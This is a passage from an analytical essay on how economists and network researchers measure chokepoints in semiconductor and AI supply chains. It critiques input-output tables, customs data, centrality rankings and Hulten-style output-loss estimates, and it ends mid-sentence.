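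Suppose packaging is 5 percent of a chip's cost and chips are 30 percent of a server's. Ignoring profits and all other inputs, the Leontief inverse looks like this:

| Output needed from | per $1 of packaging | per $1 of chips | per $1 of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 1 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Chips | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Servers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Packaging makes up 1.5 percent of what the buyer pays for the server (0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015), but no server ships without packaged chips. The 5 percent is plausible, since *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD study (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023), puts assembly, testing and packaging at about 5 percent of the value added in semiconductors.

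Economists often rank industries by hypothetical extraction, which means deleting one industry and recalculating total output. They set the industry's row and column in *A* to zero, along with the final demand for its product. If final buyers want $100 of servers, the three industries together produce 100 + 30 + 1.5 = $131.50. Without packaging, the calculation gives a total of $130, a loss of 1.1 percent, with server output still at $100.

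Server output stays the same because the Leontief model starts from what final buyers want and works backwards to the inputs needed to make it. Deleting an industry therefore reduces its suppliers' sales but doesn't affect its customers. If packagers spent a tenth of their revenue on substrate film, the extraction would also remove 15 cents of film sales, but server output would still not change.

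Economists usually justify this by assuming that customers get the missing input from somewhere outside the table. That may be reasonable for screws, but customers of a chokepoint have no other supplier. Extraction is therefore a decent way to estimate how much business Ajinomoto would lose if TSMC stopped packaging chips, but a poor way to estimate what Nvidia would lose. Models in which a missing input halts production correctly pass losses on to customers, but the modeler has to specify which inputs are essential.

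Real tables produce the same kind of result. In *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a report from Germany's ifo Institute, Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025) used American tables to estimate that semiconductors contributed about $6 billion to US national defence in 2022, roughly 1 percent of total demand for defence. They are surely right to add that chips are far more important to the armed forces than this share suggests, but the table can't show that importance.

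### Separating chips from laptops

Standard international tables group chips in one industry with finished products such as personal computers and smartphones, so it is hard to tell from them who depends on whose chips. Haramboure and colleagues separated chips from the rest of that industry. To work out what chipmakers buy and who buys chips, they used the five national tables they found that already listed semiconductors separately, from Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

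Haramboure and colleagues made educated guesses for every other country. They gave members of the European Union the average of the Japanese and American coefficients, and Singapore the average of South Korea's and Taiwan's. They gave China the same domestic coefficients as Malaysia, whose table dates from 2010. This is a weak spot in a study that ranks China among the top producers, because Malaysia is best known for assembling and testing chips, whereas China by 2018 also had large fabs and chip designers.

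For imports, they first assumed that chips made up the same share of an industry's imported electronics as of its domestic electronics. These guesses didn't add up to the chip trade that customs offices had recorded, so a balancing procedure corrected them. If the guesses implied that Germany bought $8 billion of South Korean chips and customs had recorded $10 billion, every German industry's figure for those chips would rise by a quarter. The procedure then rescaled the figures so that chips and other electronics again added up to each industry's known total, and repeated both steps until the totals agreed.

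The result covers 1995 to 2018. In 1995, Japan and the United States produced more than half of the world's semiconductor value added, and China, South Korea and Taiwan produced about a fifth. By 2018, the two groups' shares had almost exactly reversed. Haramboure and colleagues put the combined share of China, South Korea and Taiwan at around 60 percent in their summary but at "more than 50%" in the body of the study. The five largest producers had about three-quarters of the total.

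Another of their totals is puzzling. They report that the five countries with their own tables, which don't include China, had 75 percent of value added in 2018, the same share as the five largest producers. Those five producers seem to be China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Swapping China for Malaysia would leave the total unchanged only if the two countries' chip industries were about the same size, which is hard to believe. The broad shift towards Asia doesn't depend on this total, but China's exact share is uncertain.

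### Measuring reliance on foreign chips

Haramboure and colleagues also measured how much each country's industries depend on chips from abroad. For industry *j* in country *c*, they define foreign input reliance as

FIR = foreign semiconductor output needed by industry *j* in country *c* ÷ gross output of that industry

The numerator includes chips that arrive inside other products. If a German carmaker bought no chips directly from Taiwan but fitted Czech control units containing Taiwanese chips, German customs would record an import from the Czech Republic, whereas foreign input reliance would include the Taiwanese chips. A country's overall score is the average across the seven industries that use chips most intensively, weighted by their output.

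China, Malaysia and Taiwan itself were among the most exposed, because they assemble so much of the world's electronics and buy chips from one another. In the United States and most of Europe, much more of the reliance came from vehicles, machinery and other manufacturing. Nearly every country depended on the same Asian producers, so the measure gives almost the same list of critical suppliers whichever country one starts from.

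Foreign input reliance improves on customs records, but it still measures only a share of value. Chips made up about 8 percent of the value of finished electronics in 2018, compared with 2 percent for coal, oil and gas. In cars and machinery, the two shares were about equal. Haramboure and colleagues conclude that losing chips could hurt electronics makers considerably more than losing energy, but they also rely on their judgement that chips are hard to replace. The tables contain no information about substitutes or inventories.

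Ranking industries by the share of chips in their products would have wrongly identified electronics makers as the hardest hit by the shortages that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the study, carmakers suffered more, even though electronics makers are the heaviest users of chips. Electronics makers bought far more chips and mostly dealt with chipmakers directly. Carmakers often bought through intermediaries, which kept them from seeing the shortage coming, and the chips they needed were less profitable to make.

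### Where the lithography machines went

These tables leave ASML's machines out of the chip supply chain because national accounts treat buying a machine as investment. An EUV machine that TSMC buys is counted in final demand, *Y*, and not in the column of *A* that lists what Taiwan's chip industry uses. Deleting the whole Dutch machinery industry from the model would therefore leave Taiwanese chip output unchanged, which is a serious flaw in a method for finding chokepoints.

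Haramboure and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that losing capital goods takes longer to affect production than losing materials does. A fab that can't get new machines can keep running its old ones as long as it gets spare parts and servicing. This delay is a good reason to study machines separately, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

They therefore turned to customs data, which record machines like any other goods. In 2021, exports of machines for making chips and wafers came from even fewer countries than exports of logic chips did. The leading exporter depended on the type of chip, which a single ranking for "semiconductors" hides. Taiwan led in logic, South Korea in memory, and China in the mixed group that includes sensors, power devices and analogue chips, each with about a third of exports in its group.

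Hillrichs and Wölfl went much further, collecting trade figures for 72 products (16 materials, 29 kinds of equipment and 27 kinds of final chips). Seventy countries took part in this trade in 2022, but only nine regularly ranked among the top three exporters of an important product: China, Germany, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The Netherlands made the list mainly because of its equipment exports, which this ranking includes.

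The ifo report also looks at dependence in both directions. For each pair of countries, it divides the trade balance by total trade:

net share = (exports − imports) ÷ (exports + imports)

A score of 1 means that a country only sells to its partner, and −1 that it only buys. China, South Korea and Taiwan dominate exports of finished chips, but all three run deficits in semiconductor goods with Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which sell them equipment and materials. Hillrichs and Wölfl infer that bargaining power is shared, so a country that imports most of its chips from Taiwan may still have leverage over it. That is plausible, but a trade balance doesn't show which side could go longer without the other's goods. The Dutch surplus with Taiwan would shrink if Taiwan sold the Netherlands more ordinary chips, but TSMC would need ASML just as much.

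In later work, the OECD stopped measuring the industry in money. *Mapping the semiconductor value chain*, published in June 2025, examines each segment of the industry and catalogues the available datasets. For *The chip landscape*, the OECD then built a database of how many wafers the world's fabs can process, sorted by chip type and technology generation. China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have nearly 90 percent of that capacity.

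This doesn't mean that production has become more concentrated since 2018, when the top five had about three-quarters, because the older figure measures value added and includes chip design, while the newer one counts wafers. Counting capacity has the advantage that it can separate fabs that do different jobs. This matters because TSMC is nearly alone in making the most advanced logic chips, even though the ten largest manufacturers together have only about half of the world's total capacity.

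### What a customs code covers

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of codes, and researchers can't distinguish between goods that share a code. Hillrichs and Wölfl couldn't separate graphics processors from the ordinary processors in laptops, so their data can't show who exports AI chips or who makes the most advanced ones.

Broad codes also hide monopolies. The most concentrated of the 72 products in the ifo report is photographic plates, with a concentration score of 4,000 and more than 60 percent of exports coming from Japan. EUV machines come only from the Netherlands and would score 10,000 if they had their own code, so they must be counted in a broader category where other countries' machines dilute the Dutch share.

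Some codes include products that have little to do with computing. One of the two main headings for semiconductors, for example, also covers solar cells and LEDs. Haramboure and colleagues removed these from one chart of export concentration but used the full heading to estimate the chip trade in their tables. That probably inflates China's role, because China makes most of the world's solar cells.

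Customs data also leave out anything that doesn't cross a border as a good, such as a Chinese chipmaker's sales to a Chinese phone maker. Design is largely missing too, because countries publish little detail on trade in services. Hillrichs and Wölfl excluded design from their trade analysis for that reason, but a ranking without it will understate the importance of the United States.

### Removing countries from the trade network

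Researchers at the University of Virginia looked for chokepoints further upstream, among the materials that go into microelectronics. In the first of four papers in 2025, they matched 18 materials to customs codes and drew a network for each, with countries as nodes and exports as arrows. For 13 products, a single country accounted for more than half of world exports in at least one year of the past decade.

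In their second paper, the University of Virginia team simulated attacks on these networks and found that, for many key materials, removing the best-connected tenth of countries was enough to fragment the network. This confirms that trade runs through hubs, but it is less alarming than it sounds because the test removes many of the largest traders at once, ten in a network of 100 countries. The test also measures whether countries remain connected, not whether factories get enough material.

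In the third paper, University of Virginia researchers used trade data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the size of the shock that removing each one would cause. They found that the United States is unusually exposed to exporters of processed inputs, especially China, the United Kingdom, Germany and the rest of the European Union. China relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. Brazil was consistently a supplier that both China and the United States need. One possible reason is that the codes the first paper used for gallium also cover niobium, a metal that comes mostly from Brazil and is used mainly in steel.

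Finally, the University of Virginia team looked for countries that combine a large effect on trade with an unusual export pattern, reasoning that such countries would be hard to replace. The algorithm picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. The team acknowledges that these initial results underweight China's structural importance and need more validation.

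Congo and Turkey are presumably on the list because Congo is the leading source of mined cobalt and Turkey has the largest known deposits of boron. Congo has also shown that it can cut off supply. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and introduced quotas that October, and according to the Taipei Times (2026), shipments to China almost stopped in the last quarter of 2025.

Most cobalt goes into batteries and heat-resistant alloys. Chipmakers use it in the fine wiring inside processors, but the trade data don't show how much they need or how long their stocks would last. Congo is clearly a chokepoint for cobalt, at least for Chinese refiners, but a network weighted by the value of all cobalt trade can't show whether it is one for AI chips.

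The American position has a similar problem. The United States is the top recorded exporter of the noble gases that chipmakers use, although factories in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol once made most of the world's neon. The Virginia team attributes the American lead partly to domestic production and partly to long supply chains, in which gas can pass through several countries. The trade code for these gases also covers helium, which the United States exports in large quantities, so some of the exports that appear to be neon may be helium.

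China's low position is the most revealing error. In 2024, China produced 78 percent of the world's refined cobalt, but it imported most of the raw material. If Chinese factories turn the refined metal into batteries, it leaves the country as a different product or doesn't leave at all. Resources' *Just How Dependent Is the World on Chinese Supply Chains* describes a similar pattern for lithium. Countries without large manufacturing sectors have little reason to import refined lithium, but they buy finished batteries. A network of trade in materials therefore fully counts a country's ore exports but misses much of the refining that another country does for its own factories.

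Japan probably deserves its place, and if anything the data understate its position. The Virginia researchers had to track photoresist through a trade code for photographic chemicals in general, and Japan's dominance in the chipmaking grades is greater than its share of trade under that code. The Netherlands was unlikely to appear because these studies cover materials and its strength is in machines.

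### Four networks instead of one

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, argue that a country's power over chips can't be read off any single network. They start from a puzzle. The United States took part in only 13 percent of the world's trade in assembled chips in 2019, compared with 53 percent for China, and yet it managed to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent across all countries because each sale counts for both partners.)

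They divide the supply chain into four networks and score each country by its strength centrality:

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of trade between country *i* and country *j*. The sum runs over all partners, with separate scores for exports and imports. Each score is a country's total exports or total imports, so ranking exporters by it gives the same order as ranking them by market share. Beaumier and Cartwright prefer it to measures such as betweenness centrality, which counts how often a country lies on the shortest paths between others, because it shows more directly where production is concentrated. Their main contribution is to compare the four networks.

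| Network | What they counted | Main suppliers | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Citations between semiconductor patents, 1956–2019 | United States, then Japan | Japan cites others the most |
| Materials | Trade in silicon and hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | China | China for silicon |
| Equipment | Trade in production equipment, 2019 | Japan, Netherlands, United States | China, Taiwan |
| Assembled chips | Trade in finished semiconductors, 2019 | Taiwan, South Korea, then China | China |

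Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that no state is central in two or more of these networks. That conclusion depends on the threshold for "central", since Japan and the United States rank near the top in both design and equipment. Japan's rank in equipment may partly reflect wafers, because one of the codes in that network covers silicon wafers rather than machines. The equipment data do show a faint sign of EUV, since the Netherlands supplied 28 percent of Taiwan's imports of chipmaking equipment but only 7 percent of China's.

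They explain the Huawei case by arguing that a state can use its position in one network to control another. In 2019, the United States restricted American sales to Huawei, but Huawei kept buying from chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2020, Washington extended the restriction to foreign chips made with American software or technology. Foreign chipmakers stopped supplying Huawei rather than risk losing access to those tools. Huawei's chairman put the cost at up to $30 billion a year.

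This is a convincing account of how a country with a modest share of chip sales can still control who gets chips. The patent network is weaker evidence. A citation shows that one invention builds on another, but the cited country may not be able to withhold anything, since anyone can read a published patent. The chipmakers feared losing design software, American manufacturing equipment and the chip designs they licensed. Beaumier and Cartwright partly compensate by adding market shares, which confirm how completely American companies dominate design software. Those shares, and the American position in equipment, explain more of the outcome than the citations do.

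### When the country is the wrong unit

Beaumier and Cartwright contrast the Huawei case with Japan's failed attempt to coerce South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. According to reports at the time, Japan supplied about 70 percent of the hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking and about 90 percent of the photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, so market shares alone suggested that South Korea was vulnerable.

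The trade network for hydrogen fluoride instead showed China as the largest exporter by far. Neither picture was quite right, because Japan bought nearly all of its hydrogen fluoride from China, purified it and sold some of it to South Korea. The customs code doesn't separate the pure grade from the ordinary one, so the network showed China, which made the raw chemical, as the hub, although the difficult step, purification, took place in Japan.

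South Korea at first drew on its reserves of hydrogen fluoride. It also bought more from China and built up its own purification with help from Japanese companies, and its imports from Japan fell to almost nothing. By 2021, its chip exports were only 1.2 percent below their 2018 peak. Japan wasn't a chokepoint for hydrogen fluoride, because South Korea could replace the Japanese supply in less time than it could manage without it.

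Some Japanese companies moved production to South Korea or other countries to get around their own government's controls. Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that the firms, rather than Japan itself, had been central all along. Country data can't show this, because when a Japanese company starts making a chemical in South Korea, the trade statistics show South Korea becoming less dependent on Japan even though South Korean chipmakers are still buying from the same supplier.

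## Ranking firms by their position in supplier networks

A supplier network is a map whose points are firms rather than countries, with an arrow from each seller to each of its buyers. Researchers rank the firms with centrality measures. Each measure rests on a different assumption about how trouble at one firm spreads to others, and these assumptions are easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

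### Four measures and seven firms

Suppose firm A makes optics that nobody else can make. It sells them to B, the only maker of lithography machines, and B sells its machines to C, a fab. C also buys etching tools from D and E, whose tools are interchangeable. C makes chips for two designers, F and G, which have no other fab. The map has six arrows: A→B, B→C, D→C, E→C, C→F and C→G.

Degree is the number of links a firm has. C has five, B has two and the others have one each. Out-degree counts only links to customers, and in-degree counts only links to suppliers. Degree includes only direct links, so it doesn't reflect what happens to customers' customers.

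Betweenness counts how often a firm lies on the shortest paths between other firms:

*B*(*v*) = Σ σₛₜ(*v*) ÷ σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from firm *s* to firm *t*, and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum runs over all pairs that don't include *v*. The formula assumes that dependence follows the shortest route and that every pair of firms matters equally.

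Four firms are upstream of C and two are downstream, so C scores 4 × 2 = 8. B lies on the paths from A to C, F and G, so it scores 3. The others score zero because paths only start or end at them. If a second fab bought from the same suppliers and sold to the same designers, half the paths would run through it and C's score would fall to 4. An alternative supplier therefore lowers a firm's betweenness only if it already has arrows on the map.

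PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a high score to a firm if high-scoring firms point to it:

*P*(*v*) = (1 − *d*) ÷ *N* + *d* Σ *P*(*u*) ÷ *k*(*u*)

The sum covers every firm *u* with an arrow to *v*. *N* is the number of firms, *k*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85. The score of a firm with no outgoing arrows is shared among all firms. Dependence can therefore pass through any number of steps, but it weakens at each step and divides wherever the arrows branch.

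The ranking depends heavily on which way the arrows point. If they point to buyers, scores flow downstream, and the designers F and G rank above B. If they point to sellers, A ranks second, behind C, because B passes its whole score to its one supplier.

SpringRank comes from *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (2017), which tested it on faculty hiring, animal behaviour and college basketball. It treats each arrow as a spring that tries to hold the seller one level above the buyer, and looks for the levels *s* that strain the springs least:

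*H* = ½ Σ (*s*ᵤ − *s*ᵥ − 1)²

The sum runs over all arrows from *u* to *v*. Real networks contain loops, such as a chipmaker that buys software from its own customer, so some springs stay stretched or compressed. The example has no loops, so every spring can relax. A is at level 2, the three toolmakers at 1, the fab at 0 and the designers at −1. SpringRank measures how far upstream a firm is, which may have little to do with how much depends on it.

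The last column of the table shows how many other firms would have to stop if a given firm failed, assuming that no firm holds inventory and that D and E can substitute for each other.

| Firm | Links | Betweenness | PageRank, arrows to buyers | PageRank, arrows to sellers | SpringRank | Other firms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (optics) | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| B (lithography) | 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1 | 3 |
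| C (fab) | 5 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 | 2 |
| D, E (etching), each | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| F, G (designers), each | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −1 | 0 |

Betweenness ranks A, B and C in the reverse of the correct order. It also gives the irreplaceable optics maker a score of zero, the same as the two interchangeable toolmakers. SpringRank ranks A, B and C correctly, but it gives B the same score as D and E. If D had a sole supplier of screws, that supplier would reach level 2, the same level as A.

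All four measures fail here because the map shows three identical arrows into C. C needs both lithography and etching tools, but it can get the etching tools from either D or E, and no calculation on those arrows can recover that difference. The arrows would need labels for what each supplier sells and who else could make it.

Betweenness also depends on where the map stops. If a researcher adds four glass suppliers that supply A, A's score rises from 0 to 16, the same as C's, although nothing about A has changed. A firm at the upstream edge of a map always scores zero, and the most specialised suppliers of materials and parts tend to be at that edge.

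### Eight "bottleneck" firms

*Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain* (Graham, Dani and Gregoriou, 2026) applies betweenness to real chip companies. It starts with the companies in two Bloomberg stock indexes, one of 30 large semiconductor companies listed in the United States and one of 20 from around the world, and uses Bloomberg's supply chain database to build a network of 122 firms and 140 links. The database draws on company filings, news, trade publications and private communications. The paper uses betweenness rather than degree because betweenness takes the whole network into account, and because a firm in the middle of many paths could cut other firms off from one another if it failed.

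They then had to decide how many firms to call bottlenecks. A standard rule for finding the bend in a curve of scores gave 15. The curve seemed to bend more sharply after the eighth firm, and a statistical test for a sudden drop also found the drop there, so they studied the top eight in detail.

| Firm | Betweenness | Links | Why it is hard to replace, according to the case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
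| TSMC | 4,850 | 39 | Enormous, expensive fabs and packaging plants; a lead in the newest processes; close work with customers and toolmakers |
| Mentor (Siemens) | 2,848 | 24 | Specialised simulation and verification software, also used in cars and aerospace |
| Cadence | 2,441 | 25 | One set of software for chips, packages and circuit boards; influence over standards |
| Synopsys | 2,378 | 24 | Software and reusable circuit designs built into customers' workflows, which would need requalifying |
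| Tokyo Electron | 2,239 | 26 | A wide range of machines for many production steps; maintenance and software contracts |
| Lam Research | 1,913 | 22 | Process recipes tied to customers' yields; long qualification; engineers who keep the machines running |
| Nvidia | 1,756 | 4 | CUDA, its programming platform, which makes moving to other chips costly |
| ASML | 1,201 | 15 | The only EUV machines; secure access to mirrors and lasers; maintenance that needs its own software and engineers |

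TSMC's first place is plausible, but ASML's eighth place is less so because it puts the only maker of EUV machines below three competing design-software companies. One of the three, Mentor, ranks second, although its owner, Siemens, has less than half the market share of either rival. SK hynix, the largest maker of HBM, ranks tenth, below the cutoff.

Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, is in the same position as firm A in the example. It has a single link in the part of the network around ASML and isn't among the 15 highest-scoring firms, the lowest of which scores only 60. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out the deeper tiers of suppliers.

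### What the scores actually count

Connecting 122 firms takes at least 121 links, and this network has only 140. Most firms have one or two links. In a network this sparse, a firm's betweenness largely reflects how many of its neighbours have no other links.

To see why, suppose a firm has *k* such neighbours in a connected network of *N* firms, and ignore the direction of the arrows. Every path between one of those neighbours and anyone else has to go through the firm, so its score is at least

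*k*(*N* − 1 − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2

For 122 firms and *k* = 22, this comes to 2,409. Synopsys has 24 links and a score of 2,378, about what it would score if nearly all its partners dealt with nobody else. But a company that designs chips with Synopsys's software also needs a fab, and may well use Cadence's software too. Much of the score is probably due to links missing from Bloomberg's data.

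The calculation also seems to have treated links as two-way, although Graham and colleagues describe the network as directed. In a directed network of 122 firms without loops, no firm could score above 3,660 (60 firms upstream times 61 downstream), but TSMC's score is 4,850.

Nvidia's score also suggests that the paper's betweenness measure ignores the direction of supply. Nvidia has four links, and the paper lists four companies that sell to it: TSMC, Mentor, Cadence and Synopsys. If those are its four links, Nvidia only buys from firms on this map, so its directed betweenness would be zero. It could score 1,756 if paths may run from a Synopsys customer up to Synopsys, down to Nvidia and up again to TSMC, but a parts shortage would not spread along that route.

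The paper's robustness check doesn't settle these doubts. Betweenness has a rank correlation of 0.84 with PageRank and 0.86 with out-degree, but all three are calculated from the same 140 links, so any gaps in that data would affect all three. Betweenness has a correlation of only 0.29 with weighted out-degree, which accounts for how much business each link represents.

### Why the case studies are more convincing

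The case studies come closer to showing whether buyers could do without each firm. The evidence is strongest for ASML, which has no competitor in EUV machines, and for Lam Research, whose customers would have to requalify a production step before switching. It is weaker for Cadence, because part of the argument is that the company has bought other businesses and added products, which doesn't show that customers couldn't leave. The case for Tokyo Electron relies on its broad range of machines, but its strong position in photoresist tracks is a better reason to worry about losing it.

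None of the case studies estimates how long it would take customers to switch suppliers. The studies are based on company reports, analysts' notes and news articles, and companies like to tell investors that customers depend on them.

Graham and colleagues then sort the eight firms with a version of the Kraljic matrix, a purchasing tool from 1983 that classifies what a company buys by supply risk and effect on profit. Their version takes the supplier's side of the relationship. They classify TSMC and ASML as "strategic", Nvidia and Tokyo Electron as "leverage", and Lam Research and Mentor as "bottleneck". Cadence and Synopsys are "non-critical" because customers have alternatives.

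The paper concludes that TSMC and ASML are the most critical of the eight. That is surely right about ASML, but the conclusion reverses the network ranking for reasons that come from outside the network. The paper's treatment of design software is harder to accept. It calls Mentor a "bottleneck" and its two larger rivals "non-critical", although all three sell software that customers find difficult to replace.

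The revenue figures behind the matrix also need correcting. One table lists ASML's sales to TSMC as $193 billion, about five times the total revenue it lists for ASML, while another table lists those sales as $5.6 billion.

Graham and colleagues also questioned a panel of British semiconductor specialists. A government official named shortages of EUV tools as the biggest chokepoint for the most advanced chips, and another participant pointed to suppliers of advanced photoresist. No photoresist supplier has one of the 15 highest scores.

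### A map that starts from the model developers

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* covers far more organisations. After filtering, its network has 4,520 of them and 37,472 links. The paper starts with a list of 36 developers of large AI models. For each month since November 2022, software searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It also searched three business and technology news sites. A language model then read the results and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom.

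The recorded links seem mostly accurate. The paper's random check of 50 links against the original pages confirmed every field for 45. Of the other five, one was definitely wrong and four were impossible to check. The greater problem is that the search was more likely to find some links than others.

Google has the most links, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia with 1,163 and Microsoft with 1,031. Nvidia sells chips, invests in its customers and publishes models, while Google sells cloud computing, develops models and designs its own chips. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) uses company websites to map the semiconductor network, and Nvidia rapidly becomes more central there too.

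But Google and Nvidia were also on the starting list. Google was there twice, as DeepMind and Google AI, which the authors later merged. All 15 of the organisations with the most links were on the starting list of 36, and the same is true when the authors count only the supply of goods and services. A search for news about 36 companies will naturally find more links for them than for others, so these rankings are weak evidence that the top-ranked organisations are the most important.

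Among those 15 companies, Nvidia ranks fourth by number of supply links but only eighth by PageRank, behind Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The links run from supplier to customer, so PageRank favours companies with many suppliers. The same effect put F and G above B in the example.

SpringRank gives a very different list, with TSMC first at a score of 1.60. TSMC ranks high because it makes chips for companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply many others. Government agencies and corporate buyers such as Uber and Salesforce are at the bottom. The order makes sense as a rough guide to who is upstream of whom.

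The ranking is less useful for finding chokepoints. Groq, a chip designer, comes second, followed by Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, three companies that rent out computing power. All four rank above Nvidia, even though the three cloud companies rely heavily on its chips. A customer of Crusoe could switch to another cloud company much more easily than Crusoe could replace Nvidia. Nvidia probably ranks lower because it also buys from many firms, and each purchase lowers its level.

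The paper also looks for chokepoints directly. It uses an algorithm to divide the network into communities of closely linked organisations, then counts each organisation's partners in other communities. For computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners and AMD has 48. TSMC has 27, one fewer than OpenAI, even though Nvidia and AMD both depend on it to make their chips. The count measures how many of these partners a company has, but not how much each one matters.

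### How the starting list hides upstream suppliers

The software searches only for the 36 names on the list, so when it finds another company, it doesn't search for that company's suppliers. If it started from the customers of F and G in the seven-firm example, it would easily find F and G. It would often find C too, because articles about AI chips mention who makes them. It would find B only if one of those articles also discussed the fab's equipment, and it would rarely find A.

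In ASML's case, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes three relationships, all with the French model developer Mistral AI: a €1.3 billion investment, a research collaboration and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. A search for "Mistral AI" and "investment" turns up links like these, but they are unrelated to why ASML matters to the chip supply.

The SpringRank table also leaves out any organisation with a weighted degree below 50. This makes the scores more stable, but it is a bad way to filter for chokepoints, which may have very few customers, as ASML does for its EUV machines. The searches were in English, which probably makes Japanese materials makers even harder to find.

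The paper acknowledges most of this, and says that the choice of starting companies probably matters more than the other choices in the search. Adding TSMC, ASML and the main materials companies to the starting list would fill in much of the upstream part of the map without any change to the software, but the researchers would still need to know which upstream companies to add.

### The case for looking at position

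Market shares can miss a supplier that competing firms have in common, such as Ajinomoto in packaging, but a network can reveal it. Suppose D and E both buy their valves from the same firm, H. If the map also includes H's steel supplier, H has a betweenness of 5, above the lithography maker's 3. A buyer that splits its orders between D and E would still depend on H.

*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) discusses a theory of what the management literature calls nexus suppliers. These firms are critical because of their position in the network rather than because they are impressive in themselves, so buyers often fail to notice them until something goes wrong.

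Simulations also provide some support for betweenness. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) models a production network in which firms can normally substitute one input for another, then adds layers that all supplies have to pass through, like a port or a monopolist. The closer together these layers were, the less demand the network could sustain. Such unavoidable intermediaries have high betweenness. But avoidable firms can have it too, because a firm can lie on many of the shortest paths simply because the alternatives are slightly longer or missing from the map.

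Rolf and colleagues directly tested the usual centrality measures in a simulated car industry with about 73,000 firms. In each of 50,000 trials, they made a random group of suppliers fail. Customers that couldn't find a replacement in time could also fail, disrupting their own customers. The researchers traced each later failure back to the suppliers that had started it.

Of the standard measures, out-degree (the number of customers a supplier has) correlated most strongly with the damage a supplier caused, at 0.49. Betweenness and PageRank added no information about the damage beyond what out-degree provided. This weakens the case for using betweenness in the chip study, although cars and chips have different supply chains.

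The researchers then tried to identify the 50 most damaging suppliers. They found 18 using out-degree and 20 using a measure that followed the arrows three steps downstream. When they added an estimate of how many other firms could make each product, they found 32. For the products with the fewest alternative suppliers, about 30 percent of customers failed after losing their supplier, compared with 4 percent for the products with the most.

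Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the simulation makes customers fail when they can't find a substitute. It is more informative that betweenness contributed so little, even though disruptions in the model spread along the network's links.

The improvement also depends on product data that hardly anyone has. Only 6 percent of the links in the car network named the product supplied, so Rolf and colleagues filled in the rest by drawing at random from each supplier's product list. When they made the draws favour products with many suppliers, the new measure did only as well as counting firms downstream. A check against the known products suggested that this version was unrealistic, and that the main version had if anything made replacements look too easy to find.

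## Estimating how much output is lost when a supplier stops

A centrality score puts suppliers in order, but it isn't an amount of lost output. The simplest estimate of that amount needs no map of the supply chain. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to the producer's sales:

d log *Y* = λᵢ × d log *A*ᵢ

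*Y* is total output, *A*ᵢ is the productivity of producer *i*, and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. If a supplier with sales of 0.1 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent less productive, GDP falls by about 0.01 percent, whether it makes lithography machines or furniture.

Hulten's theorem can leave out the supplier's customers because an input's price already reflects how much output a small loss of it would take away further down the chain. This is because buyers keep buying an input until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs them.

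### Why sales are a poor guide to large losses

Hulten's formula can mislead when a supplier stops altogether, because that is a large change. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with American electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so by Hulten's formula the same percentage loss in either would do the same damage. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage, because most factories can't run without it, while Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

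The formula goes wrong because λ doesn't stay put. When supply of an input without good substitutes falls, buyers bid up its price, and its share of GDP rises. Each further unit lost then costs more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi capture this with a second term, with *Y* and *A* measured relative to their starting levels:

log *Y* ≈ λ log *A* + ½ × (dλ ÷ d log *A*) × (log *A*)²

This amounts to replacing the initial sales share with the average of the shares before and after the shock. For the oil crises of the 1970s, it raises the estimated loss from 0.23 percent of world output to 0.61 percent. That increase implies that oil's sales share roughly quadrupled.

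DRAM memory revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent in a year, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices, and shipments grew only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. Rising demand caused the increase, not a supplier's failure. A ranking by sales would nonetheless make memory makers look almost five times as important as a year earlier, though they were no harder to replace.

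How badly Hulten's formula fails depends on whether buyers can use something else and on whether anyone can make more of the missing good. Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model separates the two. It combines several goods into total output, with an elasticity of substitution θ. At θ = 1, buyers can substitute fairly easily, and at θ = 0 they need the goods in fixed proportions. If workers can't move between producers, total output relative to its starting level is

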